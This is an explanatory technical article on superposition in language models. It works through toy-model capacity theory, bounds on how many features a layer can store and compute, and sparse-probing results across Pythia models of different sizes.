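# How superposition in language models changes with model width and scale

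## What superposition is and what can change when a model grows

A neural network is in superposition when it represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A layer whose activity is a list of 512 numbers has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network in superposition uses more directions than that, so they overlap. Superposition matters most in interpretability research, where people try to work out what a trained network computes, because heavy overlap prevents them from reading the network one neuron at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but left open whether it would disappear in large enough models, stay a constant fraction of what the model represents, or increase.

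### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token's position, as it is updated through the layers, is called the residual stream, and its dimension, *m*, is the model's width. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

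Leaving out a normalisation step, an MLP layer does the following to the residual stream *x*:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}$$

The first matrix maps *x* to a longer vector, the function σ acts on each coordinate of that vector, and the second matrix maps the result back to *m* dimensions. A neuron is one coordinate of *a*. The function σ is usually a smooth variant of ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

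### Features and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French" or "this token is a verb", but researchers have not agreed on a definition. Gurnee and colleagues mean a property that most humans would recognise, which excludes anything a network has learned that people have not noticed. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular. The problem is worse for a study of model size, because the definition assumes that growth eventually gives each feature its own neuron.

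Most work on superposition models features as directions. Feature *i* has a direction *w<sub>i</sub>* in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength *f<sub>i</sub>* with which its feature is present:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

One reads a feature by taking the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction. The reading is exact if all the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. Otherwise, it also includes a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with that feature's direction. This error is called interference, and some of it is unavoidable when there are more than *m* features in *m* dimensions.

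Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, where a single number carries two features that are each on independently with probability *p*. The first feature has direction +1 and the second −1, so *h* = *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>. A decoder that takes ReLU(*h*) for the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) for the second is right unless both are on, which happens with probability *p*². In that case they cancel and both look absent. At *p* = 1%, this decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. So superposition works well here if the features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step filters out the interference.

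Language has many rare features. Gurnee and colleagues argue that GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons (about 5 million), though this is a plausibility argument, not a measurement. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many features, because the number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other, within a fixed small tolerance, grows exponentially with the dimension.

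### Why neurons are special, and when they are shared

A feature's direction may lie along one neuron's axis or point somewhere between the axes. In an MLP layer, we can expect some alignment with the axes because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons receive the input (1, −1), ReLU turns it into (1, 0). If the input is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so the layer's computation depends on its axes. Features on separate neurons pass through separate nonlinearities, whereas features on the same neuron can interfere with each other there. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, which encourages alignment but doesn't guarantee it.

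The residual stream has no privileged axes. If you rotate every vector in it and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model's outputs stay the same. Its 37th coordinate is therefore no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction, apart from quirks of the optimiser. It makes sense to look for dedicated neurons only in the MLP layers, but one can measure the overlap between directions in both the MLP layers and the residual stream.

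A dedicated, or monosemantic, neuron responds to only one feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in a one-billion-parameter model that fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other programming languages. They found another that responds to French text. They don't claim to have proven that such neurons are monosemantic, because the French neuron also fires on French names in text that is not French, and any practical search could miss a very rare second meaning.

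A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. One neuron in a 70-million-parameter model fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other word sequences, so we can't identify which one is present from that neuron's activity alone. We sometimes can by combining the activity of several such neurons. For example, Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in the same layer that all respond to "social security" and to much else. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in their data.

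It is tempting to treat polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition, but they are weaker evidence than that. Suppose that two features lie along the axes of two neurons, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, yet the directions are still at right angles and nothing interferes. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an essay about this confusion, describes other routes to the same appearance:

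- A small network can multiply *x* by *y* using the squares of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Its neurons then respond to mixtures of *x* and *y*, although the problem has only two dimensions.
- A network may encode features in a nonlinear way, so that they do not correspond to directions.
- In principle a network could memorise its data in something like a binary code, with no meaningful features.

The essay gives the example of a network of width 10,000 in a world of 10 million features. If the network represents ten of them, there may be a linear transformation that recovers all ten, even if the individual neurons look polysemantic. If it represents a million, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. The essay still attributes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models to superposition, which seems fair. But a count of polysemantic neurons measures superposition only indirectly,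 and a change in that count between models could have another cause. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of features rather than neurons. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

### Storing features and computing them

Superposition in the residual stream mostly stores existing features until a later layer reads them. Gurnee and colleagues call this representational superposition. Here, the interference between two features is the dot product of their directions.

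An MLP layer has the harder job of producing new features, such as "social security" from "social" followed by "security". If it has to produce more features than it has neurons, each neuron must on average help compute several, which is called computational superposition. The nonlinearity adds further interference, which Gurnee and colleagues say they do not fully understand.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Computing these values exactly takes two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover 20 inputs. When each input was usually zero, the networks represented more features than they had neurons, with some loss of accuracy.

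At least in theory, a network can store more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for particular families of true-or-false functions. The number of dimensions needed to store the outputs of *n* such functions grows only with log *n*, but a network of width *m* and fixed depth can compute at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* of them. We therefore can't infer how densely features share neurons from how densely they are packed in the residual stream.

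### What it means for a model to grow

Much of the evidence on model size comes from Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. The developers kept the architecture and the order of the training data consistent across sizes (*Pythia*, 2023), so the models are well suited to comparison. The 70-million-parameter model has 6 layers, a width of 512 and 12,288 neurons, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 524,288 neurons.

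Between these two models, the width and the number of neurons in each MLP layer both grow by a factor of 8. The neurons per layer go from 2,048 to 16,384, because Pythia has four neurons per dimension of width. The number of layers grows by a factor of a little over 5, so the total number of neurons grows by a factor of about 43. Here, "width" always means the dimension of the residual stream, and "scale" means the model's overall size, in parameters or in total neurons.

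Width and scale can change independently. Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B both have a width of 2,048, but the first has 16 layers and the second has 24. Katta (2024) notes in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* that even the number of neurons can change while the number of parameters stays fixed. Comparing the smallest and largest models in a family therefore mixes a change in width with a change in scale. It also matters whether features per neuron are counted in one layer or across the whole model, because these are different quantities.

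### Four quantities that "more superposition" can refer to

Claims that superposition rises or falls with size can concern any of four quantities.

The first is the number of dedicated neurons, and the second is that number as a share of all neurons.

The third is feature density, the number of features per neuron in an MLP layer or per dimension in the residual stream. It is the closest of the four to the definition of superposition, but it is hard to define precisely because someone has to decide which features count as represented. Shi and colleagues propose a strict version, the packing degree, which counts only overlapping features that a given type of decoder can recover to a given accuracy. In their example with two rare features in one dimension, the same network has a packing degree of 2 for the ReLU decoder and 0 for a linear decoder that has to recover more than half the variance.

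The fourth is the typical overlap between two feature directions, which we can express as the cosine of the angle between them. In a toy model from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), overlaps among strongly represented features shrink in proportion to 1/√*m* as the width *m* grows.

These quantities need not change together. In an invented example, a layer of 1,000 neurons holds 5,000 features, 200 of which have dedicated neurons. A larger layer of 10,000 neurons holds 80,000 features, 800 of which have dedicated neurons.

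| Quantity (invented example) | Smaller layer | Larger layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Features | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| Dedicated neurons | 200 | 800 |
| Dedicated share of all neurons | 20% | 8% |
| Features per neuron | 5 | 8 |
| Lowest possible typical overlap | 0.028 | 0.009 |

The larger layer has four times as many dedicated neurons, but their share falls from 20% to 8%, and features per neuron rise from 5 to 8. The larger layer therefore looks easier to interpret if we count dedicated neurons, but harder if we use their share or the number of features per neuron.

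The last row follows from a classical bound that Shi and colleagues review. For *d* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between pairs is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

This minimum falls by two thirds in the larger layer, even though that layer holds more features per dimension, because a space with more dimensions has more room to keep directions apart. Any two features therefore interfere less, but each feature overlaps with far more others, so the combined overlap is greater. The squared overlaps between one feature and all the others add up, on average, to at least *d*/*m* − 1, which is 4 in the smaller layer and 7 in the larger. The actual interference depends on how many of those other features are active at once.

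Real models are also harder to study because nobody has a complete list of their features. A researcher who tests a fixed list of a hundred familiar features might find that many of them gain their own neuron in the larger layer, but would learn nothing about the 75,000 features that the layer has added. The number of features per neuron is therefore the hardest of the four quantities to measure, although it is the one "superposition" most directly describes.

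The question for language models is which of the four quantities rise and which fall as the models get wider, and whether the same holds when models grow in other ways. More concepts may get their own neuron while the rest are packed more densely into the remaining neurons.

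## What capacity theory predicts for wider models

A wider network needs less superposition to represent the same set of features. But if more features become worth representing as the network grows, they may use the added dimensions. Researchers have studied this trade-off in small artificial networks, where they choose the features and can inspect each one's direction.

### The toy model

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each input is a list *x* of *n* feature values. A feature is active with probability *p*, in which case its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is zero. A feature with a small *p* is called sparse, and the features are independent of each other. The network compresses the *n* values into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to restore them:

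$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction *w<sub>i</sub>* of feature *i*. Multiplying *h* by the transpose of *W* takes its dot product with every direction. A negative bias *b* subtracts a little from each reading, so that the ReLU can remove small amounts of interference. Training minimises the squared error, in which each feature has a weight *I<sub>i</sub>*, its importance:

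$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the *m* most important features at right angles and dropping the rest. A network with the ReLU also does this when features are usually active. As features become sparser, the ReLU network represents more features than it has dimensions, and the less important ones overlap first.

Each extra feature helps the network but also adds interference, which hurts it. The ReLU limits this harm for two features in opposite directions, so they cause errors only when both are active.

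The smallest case has two features in one dimension. Suppose that the first has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*. With the bias set to zero, we can work out the expected loss of three simple arrangements:

| Arrangement | *W* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first feature | [1, 0] | *I* *p* / 3 |
| Keep only the second feature | [0, 1] | *p* / 3 |
| Store both in opposite directions | [1, −1] | (1 + *I*) *p*² / 6 |

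In the last row, an error occurs only when both features are active. Each output then falls short by the smaller of the two values, and the square of that smaller value averages 1/6.

Of these three arrangements, sharing has the lowest loss when *p* is below both 2*I*/(1 + *I*) and 2/(1 + *I*). Two equally important features should therefore share the dimension at any *p* below 1. If one is ten times as important as the other, they should share only if *p* is below 2/11, or about 18%. Above that, giving the whole dimension to the more important feature and ignoring the other has the lowest loss.

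Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a grid of importances and sparsities and mapped where the network ignores the second feature, stores both features, or gives the second feature the whole dimension. They call this map a phase diagram because the best arrangement changes abruptly at the borders. In a comment published with their report, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly and found another arrangement, in which the two directions can coincide when both features are important and often active.

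### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions as a budget that the network divides among its features. They define the capacity of feature *i* as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes *j* = *i*. Capacity is therefore 1 if *w<sub>i</sub>* is at right angles to every other direction, and smaller if other directions overlap with it. An ignored feature has a capacity of 0. Each feature in an opposed pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each of three features spread evenly in a plane has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Elhage and colleagues had used the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". Shi and colleagues show that multiplying the top and bottom of Elhage and colleagues' formula by the squared length of *w<sub>i</sub>*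 gives the formula above.

The capacities of all features add up to at most *m*. Let *A* = *WW*<sup>⊤</sup>, so that the denominator of *C<sub>i</sub>* equals *w<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*Aw<sub>i</sub>*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, *C<sub>i</sub>* is at most *w<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*A*<sup>+</sup>*w<sub>i</sub>*, where *A*<sup>+</sup> is the pseudoinverse of *A*. These upper limits add up to the rank of *A*, which cannot exceed *m*.

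How should a network spend this budget? Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity for a feature never increases the loss, and that some matrix *W* achieves every allocation within the limits. The loss is then lowest when

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}\;\begin{cases}\le \lambda & \text{if } C_i = 0\\[2pt] = \lambda & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1\\[2pt] \ge \lambda & \text{if } C_i = 1\end{cases}$$

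The left-hand side is the marginal value of capacity, meaning how much the loss would fall if feature *i* got slightly more of it. Each feature receives capacity until its marginal value falls to λ, a threshold shared by all features. A feature whose marginal value starts below λ gets no capacity, while one whose marginal value never falls to λ gets a full dimension. Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns. If returns increase, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing.

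Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a small network that has to output a weighted sum of squared features, with weights *v<sub>i</sub>* that measure importance. The features are independent with mean zero, and sparsity enters through their kurtosis *k*, a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values. The optimal capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

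with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. A feature gets its own dimension if *v<sub>i</sub>* is above λ, and the network ignores it if *v<sub>i</sub>* is below 2λ/(*k* − 1). For features that are uniformly distributed when active, *k* = 9/(5*p*). If *p* is 1%, *k* is 180, so a feature still gets some capacity when its importance is almost 90 times below the cutoff for a full dimension. If *p* is 60% or more, *k* is at most 3, the formula no longer applies and features never share.

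Widening the network while its features stay the same lowers λ, and both cutoffs fall in proportion. Some features that shared a dimension now get their own, and some that were not represented now share one. So even this simple theory allows a wider network to have both more dedicated features and more features in superposition.

A feature with a capacity of 1 need not have a dedicated neuron, because its direction may not lie along a neuron's axis. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer, however, many features aligned with single neurons. In their networks that compute absolute values, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while others responded to many features.

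### Six features in three to six dimensions

Suppose that there are six features, all equally important and all sparse. Three dimensions can hold them as three opposed pairs. If the network gets wider and the features stay the same, the pairs can separate one at a time:

| | *m* = 3 | *m* = 4 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in opposed pairs (capacity 1/2) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Features with their own dimension (capacity 1) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
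| Share of dimensions that serve one feature | 0% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Features per dimension | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square overlap between two features | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0 |

Here superposition decreases by every measure as the network widens. The capacity limit alone does not determine this arrangement, though. Four dimensions could also hold the six features as two triangles, each in its own plane. Every feature would then have a capacity of 2/3, and none would have its own dimension. In the toy model with zero biases and directions of length one, the expected loss from two features being active at once is (2/3)*p*² for the paired arrangement, slightly less than the (3/4)*p*² for the triangles. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks tend to form opposed pairs over a wide range of sparsities, and triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons at others.

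The squared-feature network of Scherlis and colleagues divides capacity differently. With equal importances, each of the six features gets a capacity of *m*/6, so none has its own dimension until *m* reaches 6. At *m* = 5, both models hold 1.2 features per dimension, but the model in the table has four dedicated features and the squared-feature network has none. The number of dedicated features therefore also depends on the loss and the nonlinearity. This affects how to interpret neuron counts in real models, because two networks with the same number of features per dimension could have very different numbers of dedicated neurons.

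If one of the six features is more important than the rest, it gets its own dimension at a smaller width. For very sparse features, by Scherlis and colleagues' formula, it must be at least (*n* − 1)/(*m* − 1) times as important as each of the others, which is 2.5 times at *m* = 3, 1.67 times at *m* = 4 and 1.25 times at *m* = 5. They also retrained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with six features and found a similar effect of width. With three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even if it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, but this did not happen with five.

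If the number of features doubles along with the width, from six features in three dimensions to twelve in six, the twelve features form six opposed pairs, and each feature still has a capacity of 1/2. The network still holds two features per dimension, and no feature has its own dimension. If there were nine features in the six dimensions instead, three could have their own dimension and the other six could form pairs. With eighteen, the average capacity could be at most 1/3, so the network would have to pack features more tightly or leave some unrepresented.

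Elhage and colleagues observed the proportional case in training. They gave networks many more features than dimensions, typically 400 features for 30 dimensions, and made all features equally important and equally sparse. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, so the number of features per dimension did not change.

Capacity theory's prediction for wider models depends on how fast the number of features worth representing grows with width. If it grows more slowly than the width, features spread out and more of them get their own dimension. If it grows at the same rate, the network can be as crowded as before, and if it grows faster, features are packed more densely.

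### How the stock of useful features grows

λ is lower in a wider network, so features that a narrow network ignores can become worth representing. The number of such features depends on how quickly importance declines from one feature to the next.

We can see how much this matters by applying Scherlis and colleagues' formula to two invented lists of features, each active 1% of the time. In one list, a feature's importance is proportional to 1/*i*, where *i* is its rank. In the other, each feature is 10% less important than the one before it. Both lists are long enough that the features never run out.

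| Importance of feature *i* | Width | Features with their own dimension | Features represented | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*i* | 100 | about 22 | about 1,970 | about 20 |
| 1/*i* | 1,000 | about 220 | about 19,700 | about 20 |
| 0.9<sup>*i*</sup> | 100 | about 91 | about 134 | about 1.3 |
| 0.9<sup>*i*</sup> | 1,000 | about 991 | about 1,034 | about 1.03 |

With the 1/*i* list, widening the network never reduces superposition. A network ten times as wide has ten times as many dedicated features, but they take up the same 22% of its dimensions. The same holds for other power laws, though the percentages differ. With the second list, roughly 43 features share about 9 dimensions at either width, and every other dimension holds a single feature, so the share of dimensions used for superposition shrinks as the network widens.

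Elhage and colleagues trained one network with 20 features and 5 dimensions and another with 80 features and 20 dimensions, and got essentially the same result at the larger scale. But they also changed the importances from 0.7<sup>*i*</sup> to 0.9<sup>*i*</sup>, which spread the decline in importance over roughly three to four times as many features. The formula suggests that if they had kept 0.7<sup>*i*</sup>, most of the added dimensions would have gone to dedicated features.

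A long list of gradually less important features seems more plausible for language, because there are always more rare names, phrases and facts to learn. The quantization model, discussed later, also assumes a power law. Less important features are probably also rarer, which the table doesn't account for. Rarer features can share dimensions more tightly, so a network that represents rarer features as it widens could pack its features more densely overall while also giving more of its common features their own dimension.

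### How many features a layer can store

A slightly wider model may not be able to store vastly more features, even though the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width. Small overlaps between pairs of directions do not guarantee that a decoder can recover the features when several are active.

The triangle is an extreme example. Its three feature directions are 120 degrees apart, which is as far apart as three directions can be in a plane. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their sum is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from the case where none are active.

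The limit therefore depends on how many features are active at once. Suppose that at most *s* features are active, each with a strength of at most 1. The errors from their overlaps with the feature being read can all add up, so one way to keep the total error below ε is to keep each overlap below about ε/*s*. If there are many more features than dimensions, this requires a width of at least about *s*²/ε². Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and others (2026) that covers every possible encoding read by a single linear map. A width on the order of (*s*²/ε²) log *n* is enough to read *n* features, whichever *s* of them are active. For a fixed error tolerance and small *s*, the required width is at least on the order of (*s*²/log *s*) log(*n*/*s*). A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that explains *h* needs a width of only about *s* log(*n*/*s*), but it takes much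 more computation than a dot product and a ReLU.

In all of these results, the number of storable features grows exponentially with width if *s* stays fixed. In the toy model it does not stay fixed, because each feature is active with probability *p* and so about *pn* are active at once. Elhage and colleagues derive a lower limit on the width for this case:

$$m \;\gtrsim\; n\,p\,\log(1/p)$$

At a given *p*, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the width. Up to an unknown constant factor, the limit is about 22 features per dimension at *p* = 1% and about 145 at *p* = 0.1%.

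Whether the exponential or the proportional limit applies depends on how common the features that a larger model adds are. If they are as common as the existing ones, more features are active on each input and the proportional limit applies. Exponential growth would be possible only if they were so rare that the number of features active at once hardly increased.

### How many features a layer can compute

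The known limits are much lower for the new features that an MLP layer computes. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study networks that receive true-or-false features and must output the logical ANDs of chosen pairs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition.

Their lower bound comes from counting. Suppose that the network has to produce *F* outputs, and that the same architecture must be able to produce them in any order, depending on its parameters. There are *F*! possible orders, so the parameters need about *F* log *F* bits to specify the right one. A network with *N* neurons per layer has about *N*² parameters in each weight matrix. If the number of layers and the number of bits per parameter are both fixed, the network can store on the order of *N*² bits, which gives the limit mentioned earlier:

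$$F = O\!\left(\frac{N^2}{\log N}\right)$$

Adler and Shavit show that the bound still holds if the network may be wrong on some of the inputs. They also construct a network that comes close to the bound. When at most two input features are active, this network computes *F* such outputs without error, using on the order of √*F* log *F* neurons. With *v* active features, the construction needs an extra factor of about *v*2<sup>*v*</sup> neurons, as well as a logarithmic factor, so its size grows quickly with the number of features active together.

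An upper limit of *N*²/log *N* features per layer means at most *N*/log *N* features per neuron, which rises as the layer gets wider. Between the two Pythia models compared earlier, the limit on computed features would grow about 50-fold per layer and about 6-fold per neuron. We don't know the constant factor, so we can estimate only how the limit grows, not its value. The limit leaves room for wider layers to compute more features per neuron, but it doesn't show that trained models do so.

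The counting argument applies most directly to parameters. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. Adding layers should then let a model compute more features even if its width stays the same.

A network can exceed *N*² on particular tasks. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes the ANDs of all pairs of *n* features. Each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires if at least two features in its subset are active. The average output of the neurons whose subsets contain two given features indicates whether both are active. Other active features also make some of these neurons fire, but averaging keeps the error small if few features are active.

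Computing the AND of every pair of *n* inputs takes only about √*n* neurons, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are in superposition. *N* neurons can therefore compute on the order of *N*⁴ ANDs. This does not contradict Adler and Shavit, because the outputs are always the same, so the parameters don't have to specify which ones to compute. In deep networks, small errors would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them. They argue that a network with *N* neurons per layer can then imitate a sparse logical circuit with about *N*<sup>1.5</sup> values per layer.

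These formulas describe growth in very large networks and may be of little use for real ones. Shi and colleagues note that the logarithmic factor in one version of the all-pairs construction, log<sup>8</sup> *n*, is about 25 billion when *n* is one million. The constructions also don't show what networks learn in training. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy version of the all-pairs task, reports that its model does not approach Adler and Shavit's limits, because the experiment restricts the number of neurons but allows plenty of parameters.

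Shi and colleagues review mixed evidence from trained networks. Braun and others (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. This looked like computation in superposition, because the network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and drops the rest. But Bhagat and others (2026) showed that the set-up had also mixed the inputs into the target outputs, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

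Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the task without mixing. With a squared-error loss, the network handled half of the inputs and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, each input used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. A layer that behaves like the squared-error network would use extra neurons to handle extra features one by one, and its density would not rise. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks did share neurons under a squared-error loss, so the outcome also depends on the task.

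### Assumptions that may fail in language models

The capacity calculations assume that features are independent, but in text many features occur together, such as those for cooking, ingredients and kitchen equipment. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to put correlated features at right angles. When there was not enough room for that, the networks placed them close together, and with even less room they merged two features into one direction that represented their sum. Features that rarely occurred together tended to be stored in opposite directions. A wider network might therefore separate features that a narrower one had merged, which would increase the number of represented features without any change in the data.

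Correlations between features also make superposition harder to measure. In a larger toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that the features within a correlated set were almost at right angles to one another, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. Someone who tested only features from one narrow subject could wrongly conclude that the network's features hardly overlap.

The toy models also assume that importance is known and fixed. In a language model, a feature's value depends on how much it improves the prediction of the next token, and so on what later layers do with it. A larger model may benefit more from the same feature. The marginal-value rule still applies if its assumptions hold, but we cannot use it to make a numerical prediction without knowing how importance declines across features. Hänni and colleagues also consider it an open question whether even a significant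 fraction of features are sparse.

A budget for one layer also doesn't translate directly into a budget for a transformer. All layers read from and write to the same residual stream, so its *m* dimensions have to carry the features that different layers produce and use. Extra layers could add features to the stream without adding dimensions. The budget may also not apply to some features. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts across several dimensions.

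Capacity theory describes the best possible allocation, and training may not reach it. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others (2024) on networks with enough dimensions for every feature. Random initial weights can make several features easiest to learn in the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can keep them there. A wide layer may therefore have many polysemantic neurons even when it has room to give each feature its own neuron.

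## Sparse probing across seven model sizes

According to capacity theory, a wider network could have more dedicated neurons, pack features more densely, or both. Finding out which happens requires measuring trained language models, and Gurnee and colleagues made the first systematic attempt in 2023. They searched for more than 100 known features among the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured how well a small number of neurons could detect each feature.

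### How the method works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. A *k*-sparse probe can use at most *k* neurons, all from the same layer. With *k* = 1, it is a threshold on one neuron's activation.

The features fall into ten collections: the language of a text, the programming language of a file, the source of a document, parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, word forms such as verb tense, plain-text properties such as capitalisation, compound words, LaTeX markup, and facts about people such as their occupation. Each feature is a yes-or-no question, such as "is this text French?". Gurnee and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation just after the nonlinearity. For properties of a whole passage, such as its language, they averaged each neuron's activations over the passage.

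Testing every set of *k* neurons would take far too long, so for each feature and layer, the researchers first kept the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. They then trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest coefficients, and retrained the probe on those, repeating this until they had gone from 256 neurons down to one. They call this adaptive thresholding.

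They scored the probes on held-out text with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) and recall *R* (the share of true cases that the probe finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For each feature and model, they took the score of the best layer, then averaged these scores over the features in a collection. A higher F1 at *k* = 1 in a larger model means that its best single neuron matches the feature more closely, which they interpret as a sparser representation. Of the four quantities distinguished earlier, this score bears most directly on the number of dedicated neurons, because it indicates whether a feature has at least one neuron that matches it well. It doesn't measure the share of neurons that are dedicated or the total number of features the layer holds.

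F1 also depends on how common the feature is in the test data. A probe that always predicts the feature is present gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the examples have the feature, as in the collection on people's gender, but 0.20 if 11% do, as in the collection on languages. Comparing model sizes within a collection is therefore safer than comparing different collections.

The number of neurons available to the probes differs a lot between the seven models:

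| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Total neurons | Share of each layer kept by the first filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 | 50% |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 33% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 | 25% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 | 12.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 8,192 | 196,608 | 12.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 | 10% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 | 6.25% |

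### Which features became sparser

Gurnee and colleagues found that, on average across features, representations became sparser as models grew, but the trend varied between collections of features. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser, while those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, which surprised the researchers. The smallest models had the sparsest representations of some of the simplest plain-text features.

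*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggests that even small models learn parts of speech and common compounds, but that only larger models dedicate neurons to facts about people. It also suggests that a larger model may replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which would make the broad feature look less sparse.

"Hardly changed" refers to results with a fixed number of neurons. If a probe needs 16 neurons to detect a feature in both the smallest and the largest model, it uses 0.8% of a layer in the smallest and 0.1% in the largest. So a feature whose curve stays flat takes up a smaller share of the layer in a larger model.

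A higher score at *k* = 1 could also mean that the larger model represents the feature more clearly in general, without concentrating it in fewer neurons. To tell these explanations apart, we need to compare the best single neuron with a probe that uses many neurons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides an example, although its probes read the latents of sparse autoencoders (directions that a second network learns from the model's activations) instead of neurons. Between Pythia 160M and 6.9B, the average score on four text-classification tasks rose from 55.6 to 59.7 for probes using one latent and from 79.2 to 86.0 for dense probes, which have no limit on the number of inputs, so the gap between them grew from 23.6 to 26.3 points. Gurnee and colleagues varied *k*, so their curves allow this comparison, but the scores at *k* = 1 alone do not.

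It is also unclear whether the models use the neurons that the probes find. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated (disabled) individual neurons associated with facts about people, the change had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive. The model may have computed the fact elsewhere, or other neurons may have carried the same information. The sparser representation of facts in larger models is therefore a finding about what we can read from single neurons, and we can't assume that the model depends on them.

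### Compound words in the early layers

Compound words gave the clearest evidence of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 of them, such as "blood pressure" and "prime factors", whose meanings differ from those of the separate words. The negative examples contained the first word followed by something else, or the second word preceded by something else, so a probe could not succeed by detecting only one word.

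Many individual neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, so high scores in this collection do not show that a neuron is dedicated to one compound. Adding up the activations of several polysemantic neurons can still identify a compound, as in the earlier "social security" example. Gurnee and colleagues give such examples for all 21 compounds in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

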